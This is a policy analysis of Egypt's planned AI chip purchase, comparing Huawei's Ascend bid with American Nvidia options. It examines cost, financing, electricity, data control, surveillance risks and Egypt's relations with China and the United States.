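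Epoch AI puts the price of Nvidia's B300 at roughly $40,000, hardly more than Huawei's September quote for a chip with less than a quarter of the arithmetic speed. Complete servers cost considerably more than the chips inside them. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reports that eight-chip B300 servers sell for up to $3.4 million in China, five to six times the American price, which implies a price of about $570,000 to $680,000 in the United States.

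Both American and Huawei prices may change before Egypt signs a contract. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%*, writes that server makers have told Nvidia's largest customers to expect increases of more than 15% in many cases from early 2027, again because of memory. The price of Huawei's 950PR has risen even faster. In March, Reuters gave an expected price of about 50,000 yuan (*Huawei's AI Chip Earns Credibility with ByteDance, Alibaba Orders*, 2026), and by September the card sold for more than 80,000. Egypt should ask any bidder for a fixed price that covers the whole delivery period.

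### An estimate for the whole system

A working data centre also needs servers, a network, storage, a building, and equipment for power and cooling. The estimate below covers all of these. It rests on the following assumptions:

- Huawei's chips cost $16,000 to $37,255 each, and the rest of the server adds 25% to 50%.
- Nvidia's eight-chip servers cost $570,000 to $680,000, with a further 15% at the high end for the 2027 increase.
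- The network and storage add 15% to 25% to the price of the servers.
- The building and its electrical and cooling equipment cost $5 million to $12 million per megawatt of computers. The low figure is the ratio Lee reports for Africa Data Centres Egypt, $1 billion for 200 MW.

The first Nvidia system in the table matches the order's arithmetic speed, which matters for training, and the second matches its memory bandwidth, which matters for inference. Both are sized in whole eight-chip servers.

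| Cost in millions of dollars | 2,008 Ascend 950DTs | 448 B300s (same 8-bit speed) | 1,008 B300s (same memory bandwidth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers, including chips | 40–112 | 32–44 | 71–99 |
| Network and storage | 6–28 | 5–11 | 11–25 |
| Building, power and cooling | 16–38 | 4–9 | 9–21 |
| Total | 62–178 | 41–64 | 91–145 |

For training, Nvidia would probably be cheaper, since even a heavily discounted Huawei system costs about as much as the most expensive Nvidia one. For inference, the two companies' price ranges overlap, and Huawei would be cheaper only if it charged Egypt well below its September quote. The training comparison matters more because most of the chips in the bid are for training.

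The estimate leaves out staff, taxes, spare parts and iFlytek's applications, which could add a lot to Huawei's price. It also assumes that Egypt buys the machines. If Microsoft owned them and rented them out at, say, $5 per chip per hour, 448 B300s would cost about $20 million a year. Egypt would avoid a large upfront payment, but after three years it would have spent about as much as buying the machines would have cost, without owning them.

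ServerNews reports a figure of $150 million for the Shantou cluster. This is within the Huawei range, but it cannot be used to narrow the estimate without a chip count.

### Egypt's need for foreign currency

These sums are moderate by the standards of Egypt's technology plans. theCUBE Research says the government plans to invest $500 million to $860 million a year from the 2026/27 financial year. Huawei's system would cost between 7% and 36% of one year's planned investment. But the government collects taxes in Egyptian pounds, while Nvidia suppliers want to be paid in dollars and Huawei would want dollars or yuan.

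A loan in foreign currency costs more to repay in pounds if the pound falls. In early 2022 a dollar cost about 16 pounds. After Egypt let the pound float in March 2024, a dollar cost about 50. If a ministry had borrowed $100 million for machines at the old rate, its debt would have risen from about 1.6 billion pounds to about 5 billion.

Egypt already had $161 billion of external debt in June 2025, according to its central bank, and theCUBE Research puts it above $165 billion for 2026. The Suez Canal, one of the country's main sources of dollars, earns far less than it did before attacks on ships in the Red Sea began in late 2023. Hamzawy writes that the canal has lost over 60% of its revenue, which is consistent with 2024, when revenue fell to about $4 billion from a record of more than $10 billion. theCUBE Research gives a more recent figure of $4.67 billion, which would be a partial recovery.

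The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has helped fill the gap. In March 2024 it enlarged its loan programme for Egypt, which ends in December 2026, from $3 billion to $8 billion, according to theCUBE Research. Other lenders have relied on the fund's regular reviews as a check on Egypt's finances, so borrowing could become harder if no new arrangement follows. Egypt also agreed under the programme to limit public investment, and without that limit the government would be freer to spend on data centres.

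theCUBE Research concludes that finance will decide the tender and that a dollar bid without cheap credit cannot compete. That is too strong for an order of this size. Even at $178 million, the Huawei system would add only about 0.1% to Egypt's external debt, and the central bank held around $50 billion in reserves in late 2025. Egypt could pay for either system if the presidency treated it as a priority. The argument is much stronger for the planned "mega" data centres, which could cost billions of dollars each once they are full of chips.

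### How a cheap loan can outweigh a high price

Egypt's own recent borrowing shows how widely interest rates can differ. In January 2025 the government paid roughly 9% on new dollar bonds. In October 2023 it had borrowed 3.5 billion yuan in China at 3.5%, with guarantees from two development banks. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the exchange rate between the yuan and the dollar can move and the guarantees made the Chinese bond safer for investors. They still give a realistic range for a loan of $100 million, repaid in equal yearly instalments:

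| Length and interest rate | Yearly payment | Total repaid |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years at 3.5% | $12.0 million | $120 million |
| 10 years at 9% | $15.6 million | $156 million |
| 5 years at 3.5% | $22.1 million | $111 million |
| 5 years at 9% | $25.7 million | $129 million |

A seller that arranged a ten-year loan at 3.5% could charge about 30% more than a rival whose customer borrowed at 9% over the same period, with equal yearly payments. With five-year loans, the advantage falls to about 16%. Five years is closer to the useful life of an accelerator, and Egypt would be unwise to spend a decade paying for chips it may want to replace in 2031.

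### What China could lend

Chinese state banks have financed Huawei's customers before. theCUBE Research cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that put Chinese state support for Huawei at up to $75 billion, a total the company disputes. The support included more than $30 billion in credit lines for Huawei's customers from the China Development Bank and the Export-Import Bank of China. Analysts said the support let Huawei undercut its rivals by around 30%.

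The finding is only partly relevant to Egypt. A credit line is an upper limit on lending, so customers may have drawn much less than $30 billion. The investigation dates from 2019 and mainly covers telephone networks, and Chinese state lending to African governments has fallen far below its 2016 peak. But Egypt remains an important borrower. The Export-Import Bank of China agreed to lend it about $1.2 billion for an electric railway to its new capital, and Chinese banks helped finance the business district there. A loan for an order like Huawei's would be small in comparison.

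A Chinese state bank would also worry less about General Prohibition 10 than an Egyptian or European bank that needs access to dollars. Egypt could therefore find it hard to replace a Chinese lender later.

theCUBE Research goes further and says that Huawei has priced its offer in a currency Egypt can obtain. No published account of the bid names a currency or mentions a loan, so this is a guess. Egypt does have some access to yuan through a swap line, an arrangement in which the two central banks exchange their currencies and later reverse the exchange. theCUBE Research reports that Egypt has doubled the line. If the starting point was the 18 billion yuan agreed in 2016, it is now worth about $5.4 billion, and the highest estimate for Huawei's system would use about 3% of it.

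The swap would only postpone the difficulty, because Egypt must eventually return the yuan and earns little yuan itself. It buys far more from China than it sells there. Hamzawy reports that the two governments also committed to trade more in their own currencies during Xi's visit in September. That would help with this purchase only if Huawei accepted pounds or Egypt exported more to China.

### What the United States could lend

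The Trump administration created its AI export programme by executive order in July 2025. Companies form a consortium and propose a complete package of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security and applications for a foreign customer. The Commerce Department selects packages, and officials from several agencies then help arrange export licences and federal finance. The State Department's plan for Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft would fit this design well. However, The Next Web reported that the programme still had no deals in August 2026, and no American financing for the Egyptian tender was publicly known by early December.

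The most suitable lender is the Export-Import Bank of the United States, which lends to foreign buyers of American goods or guarantees their loans from commercial banks. It usually covers up to 85% of a contract, so Egypt would have to provide almost $10 million of its own for the $64 million Nvidia system in the table. Since 2019 the bank has run a programme for competing with China in AI and other technologies, with more flexible rules on how much of a product must be American. The law that set up the programme authorised the bank only until 31 December 2026, so later lending depends on Congress renewing that authority.

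The bank also follows an agreement among wealthy countries that sets minimum interest rates for export credit. China has not joined it, so Chinese state banks can lend at lower rates. An American loan could still cost Egypt considerably less than 9%, although the bank would add a fee for the risk that Egypt does not repay.

A second agency, the US International Development Finance Corporation, mainly supports private investment, so it would suit a data centre that a private company owned and rented to ministries better than machines the state bought. That arrangement might help Egypt's budget, since the company would borrow the money. But the company would probably want a long contract with rent in dollars, which would leave the government with the currency risk.

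So Washington has the means to match a Chinese loan on an order this small, though there is no evidence yet that it has offered to.

### How much electricity the cluster would use

Huawei lists a cabinet of 64 Ascend 950DTs at about 100 kilowatts, including the ordinary processors that feed them. The training cloud's 22 cabinets would therefore draw 2.2 MW, and all 2,008 chips about 3.1 MW. This exceeds both an estimate based on Nvidia's H100 servers and the power that the first phase of Telecom Egypt's Regional Data Hub can supply. The cabinets also need liquid cooling, which most hosting centres built for racks of 5 to 10 kilowatts do not have.

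An eight-chip B300 server draws about 14 kilowatts, so the 448 B300s needed to match the order's arithmetic speed would draw 0.8 megawatts, a quarter as much. Nvidia's newest chips, the Rubins, would need even less power. Two racks of 72 Rubins would more than match that speed, and Nvidia allots 227 kilowatts to each rack.

Cooling and electrical losses add to the power the computers use. ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, says an integrated liquid-cooled data centre can use as little as 1.1 times the power of its computers, compared with about 1.4 to 1.6 times for traditional designs. The table is based on the assumption that every system uses 1.3 times the power of its computers and runs at full load all year.

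| System | Computers | With cooling | Energy per year | Cost at 5 cents per kWh | Cost at 10 cents per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,008 Ascend 950DTs | 3.1 MW | 4.1 MW | 35,700 MWh | $1.8 million | $3.6 million |
| 1,008 B300s | 1.8 MW | 2.3 MW | 20,100 MWh | $1.0 million | $2.0 million |
| 448 B300s | 0.8 MW | 1.0 MW | 8,900 MWh | $0.4 million | $0.9 million |
| 144 Rubins | 0.45 MW | 0.6 MW | 5,200 MWh | $0.3 million | $0.5 million |

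In August 2024, Egypt set its top commercial electricity rate at about 2.3 pounds, or roughly 5 US cents, per kilowatt-hour. Extra electricity costs the country closer to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour when it has to import the fuel. A modern gas power station burns about 7,000 British thermal units (Btu) of gas per kilowatt-hour, so liquefied gas at $13 per million Btu costs about 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, before the cost of the power station or the grid.

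For the same 8-bit arithmetic, Huawei's chips would cost $1.3 million to $2.7 million more a year to run. Over five years that adds up to $7 million to $13 million, much less than the uncertainty about the price of the chips. Huawei could offset the extra running cost with a discount of about $3,300 to $6,700 per chip.

Efficiency would matter far more in the "mega" data centres. If the grid could spare only 100 MW for a site, Ascend 950DTs would give Egypt about a quarter of the computing power that B300s would, and no discount on the chips would make up for that.

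### Power cuts and gas

Egypt generates most of its electricity from natural gas, and gas shortages led to planned power cuts in the summers of 2023 and 2024. The cuts usually lasted one or two hours a day and reached three hours at times in June 2024. The government ended them that July after spending more than $1 billion on emergency fuel imports.

Egypt still produces much less gas than it needs. Its output fell from about 7 billion cubic feet a day in 2021 to little more than 4 billion in 2025. It makes up the difference with pipeline gas from Israel and liquefied gas delivered by ship. A regional war can interrupt both. Israel stopped its deliveries for about two weeks in June 2025 while fighting Iran. In 2026 the conflict with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, as Hamzawy notes. About a fifth of the world's liquefied gas had passed through the strait, so Egypt must compete with many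 other buyers for the remaining cargoes.

The proposed cluster is too small to make this noticeably worse. At 4.1 MW, it would add about 0.01% to Egypt's peak demand of nearly 40,000 MW. The government could also exempt it from planned cuts. Otherwise, diesel generators could power it through a three-hour cut on about 3,300 litres of fuel, with batteries covering the seconds before they start. Without batteries, every cut would stop any training run in progress, and engineers would have to restart it from the last saved copy.

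Seven "mega" centres of 100 MW each would together draw power equal to almost 2% of national peak demand, day and night, and would probably require new power stations or large solar farms with storage.

### The Microsoft and G42 project in Kenya

Kenya has already faced this problem. In May 2024 Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion data centre at Olkaria, where Kenya generates electricity from underground heat. G42 would build it and Microsoft would run its cloud services there. The companies planned to open the first 100 MW within two years and eventually expand to 1,000 MW.

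The project had American technology and a wealthy Emirati partner, but it had failed by May 2026 because Kenya did not have enough power infrastructure, according to theCUBE Research. Kenya's peak demand is about 2,400 MW, so the first phase alone would have taken about 4% of it and the full project more than 40%.

Financing can also stop a project like this. The owner has to spend most of the money before it has many local customers, so it will often ask the host government to promise to rent a certain amount of capacity, whether or not the government needs it. If Egypt promised to rent 10 MW and its ministries used only 4 MW, it would still pay for the other 6 MW, probably in dollars.

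An American bid that only matched Huawei's 2,008 chips would need about 1 to 2.3 MW, less than a fortieth of Olkaria's first phase, so it would avoid most of these difficulties. The risk would grow if Washington tried to beat Huawei by offering Egypt a much bigger data centre. Egypt should therefore ask either bidder to name the site and the grid connection before Egypt pays a deposit. It should also commit to renting no more capacity than its ministries already have work for.

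## Who would control the data and the surveillance system

Egyptian agencies could run surveillance software on Huawei or American chips. The choice of supplier matters more for whether a foreign company or government could also read the data.

### The applications in the proposal

The system that Huawei and iFlytek proposed would check people and vehicles against the population database. It would also provide "situation awareness", which usually means combining cameras, sensors and records so that officials can follow events as they happen. According to the documents, as quoted by The Next Web, the system would give a "one screen panoramic view of the city".

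One slide of the presentation shows examples of "basic video applications" that carry the insignia of China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the national police. The companies may simply have reused material from a Chinese police project. The slide is good evidence that they are offering Egypt the kind of technology Chinese police use, but not that the ministry would have access to the Egyptian system. Lee found that much of the Chinese technology business in the Middle East is in surveillance and smart cities, so the offer fits a regional pattern.

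theCUBE Research adds that the system would connect to the civil registry. In Egypt this would probably be the same thing as the population database, because a department of the interior ministry keeps the records behind the national identity card. No published account gives the number of cameras or shows that Egypt has agreed to connect the database.

### How the system would identify a person

A camera sends video to a server, where one model finds the faces and vehicles in each frame. A second model turns each face into a list of several hundred numbers, and two pictures of the same person should produce similar lists. The software compares the new list with those calculated from identity-card photographs and retrieves the name, address and identity number of the closest match. Vehicles are easier to identify, because the software can read the number plate and look up the owner.

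If the system saves every match with a time and place, an official can find out where someone went last month and who was nearby. A language model could let officials search these records in ordinary Arabic. Separate cameras are much less intrusive because someone has to watch the recordings.

Searching the face database takes little computing power. At 512 numbers per face and two bytes per number, the lists for 70 million adults would need about 72 GB, which fits in the memory of one Ascend 950DT. At a fifth of its peak speed, that chip could compare more than a thousand faces a second with the whole database. Processing the video takes more computing power. If one chip handled 50 cameras, a network of 6,000 would need 120 chips, or 6% of Huawei's order. Egypt could therefore run facial recognition on a large scale even if it never received the Ascend chips.

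False matches are a bigger problem. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons. Searching for one face among 70 million photographs would then return about 70 wrong people. If police instead checked a million faces a day against a watch list of 10,000 people, the system would raise about 10,000 false alarms daily. The best programs do better with clear photographs, but street cameras often produce poor ones. Egypt should test any system on its own cameras before buying it, and police should not arrest anyone based on a match alone.

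### Location, operation, keys and law

Control over the data depends on where it is held, who operates the machines, who holds the encryption keys and whose law can compel disclosure. Only the location is reasonably clear for the Huawei bid, and none of the four is settled for an American one.

| Kind of control | Huawei system | American system |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the data | Egypt | Probably Egypt |
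| Operator | Not public | Not public; possibly Microsoft |
| Holder of the keys | Not public | Not public |
| Law that can compel disclosure | Egyptian law, and Chinese law if Huawei or iFlytek can reach the data | Egyptian law, and American law if an American provider controls the data |

theCUBE Research describes Huawei and iFlytek as the proposed operators, but neither The Next Web nor Al-Eqtisadiah reports any operating terms. Huawei's engineers would almost certainly install the machines and help run them at first, since few Egyptians have worked with Ascend.

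The data centre's operator may be able to see the data even if an Egyptian agency holds the encryption keys. Encryption protects data on a disk or in a cable, but an ordinary server has to decrypt a photograph before a model can process it, and an administrator with full access could copy it at that point. Some newer chips, including Nvidia's H100 and its successors, can shield data from the administrator during processing. Egypt should ask Huawei whether the 950DT can do the same.

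Egyptian staff could also run the machines on a network with no connection to the internet, inspect updates before installing them, and supervise any visiting engineers. Repairs would take longer, and Egypt would need more trained people from the start. Egypt could take these precautions with either supplier's hardware, but not if it rented computing from Microsoft's or Huawei's public cloud.

### American and Chinese disclosure laws

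The CLOUD Act of 2018, the main American law on data stored abroad, covers customer data in the "possession, custody, or control" of companies that provide communication or computing services, according to the official text in govinfo's *Title 18*. Microsoft would have to comply with American orders for data if it ran the Egyptian data centre. Nvidia would not normally hold customer data, so if Egyptian staff ran Nvidia machines themselves, there would be no provider that American police could order to hand it over.

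The Justice Department maintains that this provision gave American law enforcement no new authority to acquire data and did not change which companies are under American jurisdiction. Investigators generally need a judge's warrant, based on evidence of a crime, to obtain the contents of a customer's files. The act also allows data-sharing agreements with other governments. Morrison Foerster's *The CLOUD Act One Year Later* explains that these must be "encryption neutral", meaning they neither require decryption nor prevent a government from ordering it. A provider that had only encrypted files and no keys could disclose little of use.

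For a foreign ministry or army, American intelligence law is a greater concern than the CLOUD Act. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allowed intelligence agencies to make American companies help collect the communications of foreigners abroad, without a separate warrant for each person. Congress passed it in 2008 and has to renew it periodically. Comparisons of the two suppliers that cover only the CLOUD Act therefore make the American option look safer than it is.

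China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is broader and vaguer. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to request that help. The law does not require a court order. People can complain to a higher authority, but the law sets out no procedure for challenging a request in court.

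The law does not mention data held abroad, and Article 8 requires the agencies to respect the rights of individuals and organisations. Chinese officials have said Beijing does not ask companies to spy for it in other countries. Huawei says it has never received such a request and would refuse one. Outsiders cannot check these assurances, and a Chinese company would find it very hard to defy China's security services.

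American law gives a company more chance to resist government demands for data than Chinese law does, partly because the company can go to court, although some of those proceedings are secret. But neither country can force a supplier to hand over data it cannot reach. Egypt would protect its data more by keeping both companies' staff away from the population database than by choosing between the two legal systems.

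### The African Union headquarters

Le Monde reported in January 2018 that computers at the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. China had paid for the building, and Huawei had supplied equipment for its data centre. According to the newspaper, technicians noticed in January 2017 that the network was busiest between midnight and two in the morning, when the offices were almost empty. A later search found hidden microphones.

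China, Huawei and the African Union's leadership denied the report, which relied on unnamed sources. Nobody has published the technical evidence, and theCUBE Research notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the transfers worked. Even if the transfers took place, Huawei may not have been responsible, because other contractors or outside hackers could have had access. The African Union signed a new cooperation agreement with Huawei in 2019, which could mean that its leaders did not believe the story or that they valued Chinese support too much to act on it.

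The case is a reason for Egypt to monitor all traffic leaving the data centre, but it does not prove that Huawei's equipment sends data to China. American equipment has carried a similar risk. Documents published in 2014 showed that the US National Security Agency had intercepted network equipment on its way to foreign customers and installed surveillance tools in it.

### Uganda and Zambia

The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2019 that Huawei employees had helped the Ugandan and Zambian governments spy on political opponents. In Uganda, security officials wanted to read the encrypted messages of Bobi Wine, a musician and opposition politician. The officials failed on their own, and Huawei technicians then reportedly helped them use spyware to get into a WhatsApp group. Police then stopped a planned rally and arrested Wine and dozens of supporters. In Zambia, technicians reportedly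 helped the authorities locate the people behind an opposition news site, and the police arrested them.

Huawei and both governments denied the allegations. The newspaper found no evidence that Beijing directed the work or that Huawei's leaders in China knew of it. It also did not show that any special feature of Huawei's products made the spying possible. An engineer from another company with the same skills and access might have been able to help in the same way.

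These cases are closer to the main danger for Egyptians than the African Union case, because the spying was for the customer and not for China. Better evidence of how governments use such systems came from Uganda the following year, when police said that footage from their Huawei-supplied camera network had helped them find suspects after protests over another of Wine's arrests. The police were officially using a system they had bought, and keeping the data inside Uganda could not have prevented this.

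A contract with either supplier could ban its technicians from taking part in investigations and require a record of everything they do on the machines. The ban would be hard to enforce if the agency keeping the record was also the one asking the technicians for help.

### iFlytek

iFlytek sells speech recognition, translation, education and medical products. Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that the company had supplied Chinese police with equipment for collecting voiceprints, which are measurements of a voice that a computer can use to recognise the speaker. The customers included police in Xinjiang, the western region where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. Human Rights Watch also reported that iFlytek had helped the Ministry of Public Security build a national voiceprint database.

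Voiceprints allow software to search recorded phone calls for a particular person, even one using a borrowed phone. The published accounts of the Egyptian offer mention recognising people and vehicles, but not voices. If officials later wanted to add voice recognition, iFlytek would have the experience to do it.

The United States put iFlytek on the Entity List, accusing it of helping to repress Muslims in Xinjiang, and Human Rights Watch's findings support that accusation. The listing is an administrative decision, not a criminal conviction.

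American technology has also played a part in surveillance in Xinjiang. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation in Washington, found that data centres there process biometric and behavioural data to target ethnic minorities, and that compatibility with American technology is still a requirement. Egypt could buy Huawei's chips without the iFlytek surveillance software, which an AI school tutor or medical model does not need.

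### Egypt's data-protection law

Egypt passed its Personal Data Protection Law, No. 151, in 2020. It gives people rights over their electronic data and requires organisations that collect or process the data to obtain licences from a Personal Data Protection Center. Biometric data count as sensitive and receive extra protection. Article 26 provides for the licensing of visual surveillance in public places, according to the Egyptian newspaper Veto.

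Moving personal data abroad is a crime unless the sender meets the law's conditions, which include protection at least as strong as Egypt's. Penalties include three months in prison and a fine of up to 5 million pounds, or about $100,000, according to Akhbar EG's *الحبس 3 أشهر وغرامة 5 ملايين جنيه* (2026). The penalties could discourage a private hospital from using a foreign cloud, but the fine is trivial for a company the size of Huawei or Microsoft.

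The law took a long time to have much effect. The government did not issue the regulations until November 2025 and gave organisations until 1 November 2026 to comply. Shortly before that deadline, Masaar's *As the Compliance Deadline Nears* (2026), an analysis by an Egyptian digital-rights group, found that the law gives the center 90 days to decide on a licence, while the regulations give it 90 working days, roughly four months or more. If the center does not answer in time, the application counts as rejected, so an organisation could miss the compliance deadline because of an official delay. Masaar's *‘Wasl’ Newsletter* (2026) was still highlighting the problem on 11 November.

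theCUBE Research described the center in September as not yet operating. That may have been too harsh, since Masaar refers to guidelines the center had issued for applicants. Its ability to handle applications on time was still in doubt in October, and a few weeks after the deadline is too early to judge how strictly it will enforce the law.

Article 3's exemption for national security bodies matters more for the proposed surveillance system than any of these delays. The law defines these bodies as the presidency, the defence and interior ministries, the General Intelligence Service and the Administrative Control Authority. The interior ministry runs the police and the population database. The police could therefore match faces from the street against identity photographs without a licence, although a shopping centre would need one for cameras in its public areas. Security bodies also have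 seats on the center's board, so the center is unlikely to restrain them.

Article 57 of Egypt's constitution guarantees privacy and requires a reasoned court order for monitoring private communications, but it does not set specific rules for facial recognition in public streets. Parliament could require a judge's approval for searches of the population database, a time limit on stored matches, and an independent body to inspect the search records.

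### Surveillance in Egypt and its Western suppliers

The best parallel to Huawei's offer in Egypt is a surveillance system from the American company Honeywell. In February 2019 Honeywell signed an agreement to provide it for the New Administrative Capital, the city Egypt is building east of Cairo. Egyptian Streets' *City-Wide Security Cameras to Cover Egypt’s New Capital* (2019) quotes Honeywell's plan to join video from more than 6,000 cameras and other security systems in "a single point of control". A spokesman for the city's developer put the contract at $31 million, according to Enterprise's *Honeywell signs agreement with Egypt to develop NAC security system* (2019).

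Context's *CCTV cameras will watch over Egyptians in new high-tech capital* reports that Honeywell advertised a "holistic city view" and software that could monitor crowds and pick out suspicious people. This is very similar to Huawei's one-screen view. The known difference is the Huawei system's connection to the population database, which could allow it to identify people in a crowd by name. Honeywell's published descriptions do not mention such a connection.

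Officials say that the cameras will detect crime and improve safety, and that Egyptian law and international standards will protect the data. They also have a wider security case, because Egypt has suffered severe terrorist attacks, including one on a Sinai mosque in 2017 that killed more than 300 people. In June 2026 the acting communications minister told a Senate committee that AI security was part of protecting critical infrastructure, according to *MCIT: AI Security Emerges as Pillar of Egypt's Digital Sovereignty Strategy* (Moawad, 2026). Some residents want the cameras too, including a software engineer with a flat in the new capital, who told Context that he trusted the government and expected the systems to make life easier.

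Critics point to how the Egyptian state already uses surveillance. Marwa Fatafta of the digital-rights group Access Now told Context that cameras across the city would help the authorities stop peaceful protests. Tony Roberts, who studies surveillance in Africa at the Institute of Development Studies, said the state uses surveillance information against journalists and opposition figures whom it jails and tortures. *AI for Individual Rights*, a Human Rights Foundation newsletter, warns that Huawei's bid would give the government greater technical means to watch dissidents.

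In 2023 the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found forensic evidence that someone had repeatedly tried to infect the phone of Ahmed Eltantawy, a former member of parliament who planned to run for president, with Predator, spyware from a company based in Europe. The researchers attributed the attempts to the Egyptian government with high confidence. They also found that the attack probably relied on network equipment from the Canadian company Sandvine.

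The government therefore already has powerful tools from several countries. *From creaking Cairo, Egypt plans high-tech leap with new capital* (2021) quotes Steven Feldstein, a specialist in digital repression at the Carnegie Endowment, who doubted that the new capital's cameras would add much to surveillance that was already "very extensive". He may have underestimated automatic identification. Spyware and informers are practical only against a limited number of people, but a camera network connected to the population database could identify thousands of people at a demonstration within minutes.

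### Whether an American offer would restrict surveillance

It is unclear whether Washington would use export-licence conditions to limit surveillance. Honeywell, an American company, has already sold Egypt a city-wide surveillance system with no publicly known restriction on its use.

In February 2024 the US Commerce Department put Sandvine on the Entity List because Egypt had used its products to block news sites and target political opponents. The department removed it that October, after Sandvine had agreed to leave Egypt and dozens of other countries. The penalty came years after the sale and applied to the supplier, so it did not help people the authorities had already targeted.

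An American operator could step in more quickly. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that Israeli military intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft could do the same in Egypt only if it ran the machines. That arrangement would give Egyptians some outside protection, but it would also let a foreign company switch off a government service, which Cairo wants to avoid.

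A licence condition against mass surveillance would be hard to enforce on machines that Egypt ran itself. American inspectors could count the chips, but they would need access to the software and search records to see what the chips were doing. Egypt could move facial recognition to a few older servers and keep the American machines for permitted work. The condition would have little effect unless it also covered the population database and Egypt let an independent auditor see who had searched that database.

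## Whether Egypt has to choose

So far, Egypt has been able to deal with both Washington and Beijing. In September 2026 its communications ministry signed a technology memorandum with China's main planning agency and backed a private data centre that will use Nvidia chips. It was also drafting a memorandum with Nvidia. Neither government is known to have objected in public.

### Xi's visit to Cairo

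Xi Jinping paid a state visit to Egypt on 1 and 2 September. Hamzawy's total of 25 agreements is a round figure for documents of different kinds. Tabikha (2026), in *Egypt and China take united stance on Nile water, Palestine and Taiwan*, separates them into five formal deals and more than 20 other cooperation documents. The Egyptian newspaper Veto lists the five that officials signed in front of the two presidents:

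- a memorandum on priorities for linking Egypt's Vision 2030 development plan with China's Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of infrastructure investment abroad;
- an agreement on economic and technical cooperation;
- a memorandum on industry and supply chains;
- a memorandum on information technology;
- a memorandum between the Suez Canal Economic Zone and China's commerce ministry.

A memorandum usually records what two governments intend to do and does not oblige either to buy anything. Raafat Hendy, the communications minister, signed the memorandum on information technology with the head of China's National Development and Reform Commission. Business Today Egypt's *Egypt & China sign 5 agreements to expand strategic cooperation* also gives its subject as information technology, but the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with President Abdel Fattah El-Sisi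 of Egypt* (2026) mentions a document on artificial intelligence and none on information technology. These are probably the same memorandum, since no other agreement on the Egyptian list fits. Without a published text, it is impossible to tell whether the memorandum covers chips or data centres.

The Egyptian Presidency has published the joint statement as the *Egypt-China Joint Communiqué on the Further Deepening of their Comprehensive Strategic Partnership* (2026). In it, the two presidents encouraged companies from both countries to work together on AI, and agreed to expand cooperation on cloud computing, data centres, semiconductors and cybersecurity. Egypt also praised China's plan for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, without promising to join it. The text does not mention Huawei, the tender or any chip, so a Huawei contract would be consistent with it but is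 not required by it.

China also commended Egypt's "principle of strategic balance", Cairo's name for keeping good relations with competing powers. The commendation also appears in the Chinese version, according to the translation in Sinocism's *Joint Statement Between the People's Republic of China and the Arab Republic* (2026). Beijing has therefore publicly approved the policy under which Egypt also deals with Washington, and would look inconsistent if it complained about Nvidia chips in Egyptian data centres.

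The presidents welcomed the renewal and enlargement of the currency swap line and encouraged banks in both countries to support the "green and digital transitions". This is the closest the text comes to Chinese finance for a data centre, but it mentions no specific bank or sum. They also agreed to use their own currencies more in trade and investment. Magdy (2026), in *China builds ‘soft power’ with Egypt as Jinping cultivates relationships*, puts trade between the two countries at about $20 billion a year. Egypt's exports account for less than $2 billion of that, according to an economist quoted in The Media Line's *As US-Egypt Relations Strain, China Expands Influence in Cairo*. Even if China paid for all those exports in yuan, the money would cover only about a ninth of Egypt's imports from China.

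### Military ties with both powers

The Chinese and Egyptian air forces held their second joint exercise, Eagles of Civilization, in August. Magdy reports that Chinese J-16 fighters flew with Egypt's French-made Rafales from several Egyptian bases, in the first combat exercise to pair the two aircraft. Egypt has far more American F-16s than Rafales. Using the Rafales gave Chinese pilots less chance to study American aircraft, whether or not Egypt chose them for that reason. During Xi's visit, El-Sisi said Egypt was ready to strengthen military and security exchanges, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

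Egypt's military relationship with the United States is much larger. Washington has given Egypt about $1.3 billion in military aid in most years since the late 1980s, and Egypt spends it mainly on American equipment. One year's aid is more than seven times the highest estimate for the whole Huawei system, $178 million. When the Trump administration froze most foreign aid in January 2025, it exempted military aid to Egypt and Israel. Egypt also hosts Bright Star, a large exercise with American forces that began in 1980 and last took place in 2025.

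The United States needs Egypt too. In October 2025 El-Sisi and President Trump co-chaired a summit on the Gaza ceasefire in Sharm el-Sheikh. Hamzawy writes that Washington remains a very important partner for Cairo on Israel and Palestine, Libya and Sudan. Cutting aid over 2,008 chips would put that cooperation at risk.

Some analysts see Egypt moving further towards China. Walid Kazziha, a former professor at the American University in Cairo, told The Media Line before Xi's visit that the West had been "stingy" with military equipment and that China would sell arms on easier terms. He also thought Egyptians found their alliance with the United States increasingly embarrassing. Even so, the arms and aid figures suggest that replacing the American relationship would take Egypt many years.

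An earlier arms deal is a better guide to what Washington will tolerate from Egypt. In 2018 Egypt agreed to buy about two dozen Su-35 fighters from Russia. The US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, warned in 2019 that the purchase would bring sanctions, and Egypt is not known to have received any of them. Yet Egypt had bought other Russian fighters and attack helicopters a few years earlier without American sanctions. Washington tolerated Egypt's ties with Russia in general but opposed a purchase it considered important enough.

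### Whether Washington would object to Huawei

No American official is known to have publicly threatened Egypt's aid over the Huawei bid, and no campaign in Congress against the bid is publicly known. The State Department is known to have responded by looking for a rival offer. This could change if Egypt signed with Huawei. Fortune's *US Mulls Letting UAE Buy Over a Million Leading Nvidia Chips* (2025) reports that in 2024 members of Congress pressed the Biden administration over the Chinese ties of G42, which had agreed to drop Huawei to clear the way for its partnership with Microsoft.

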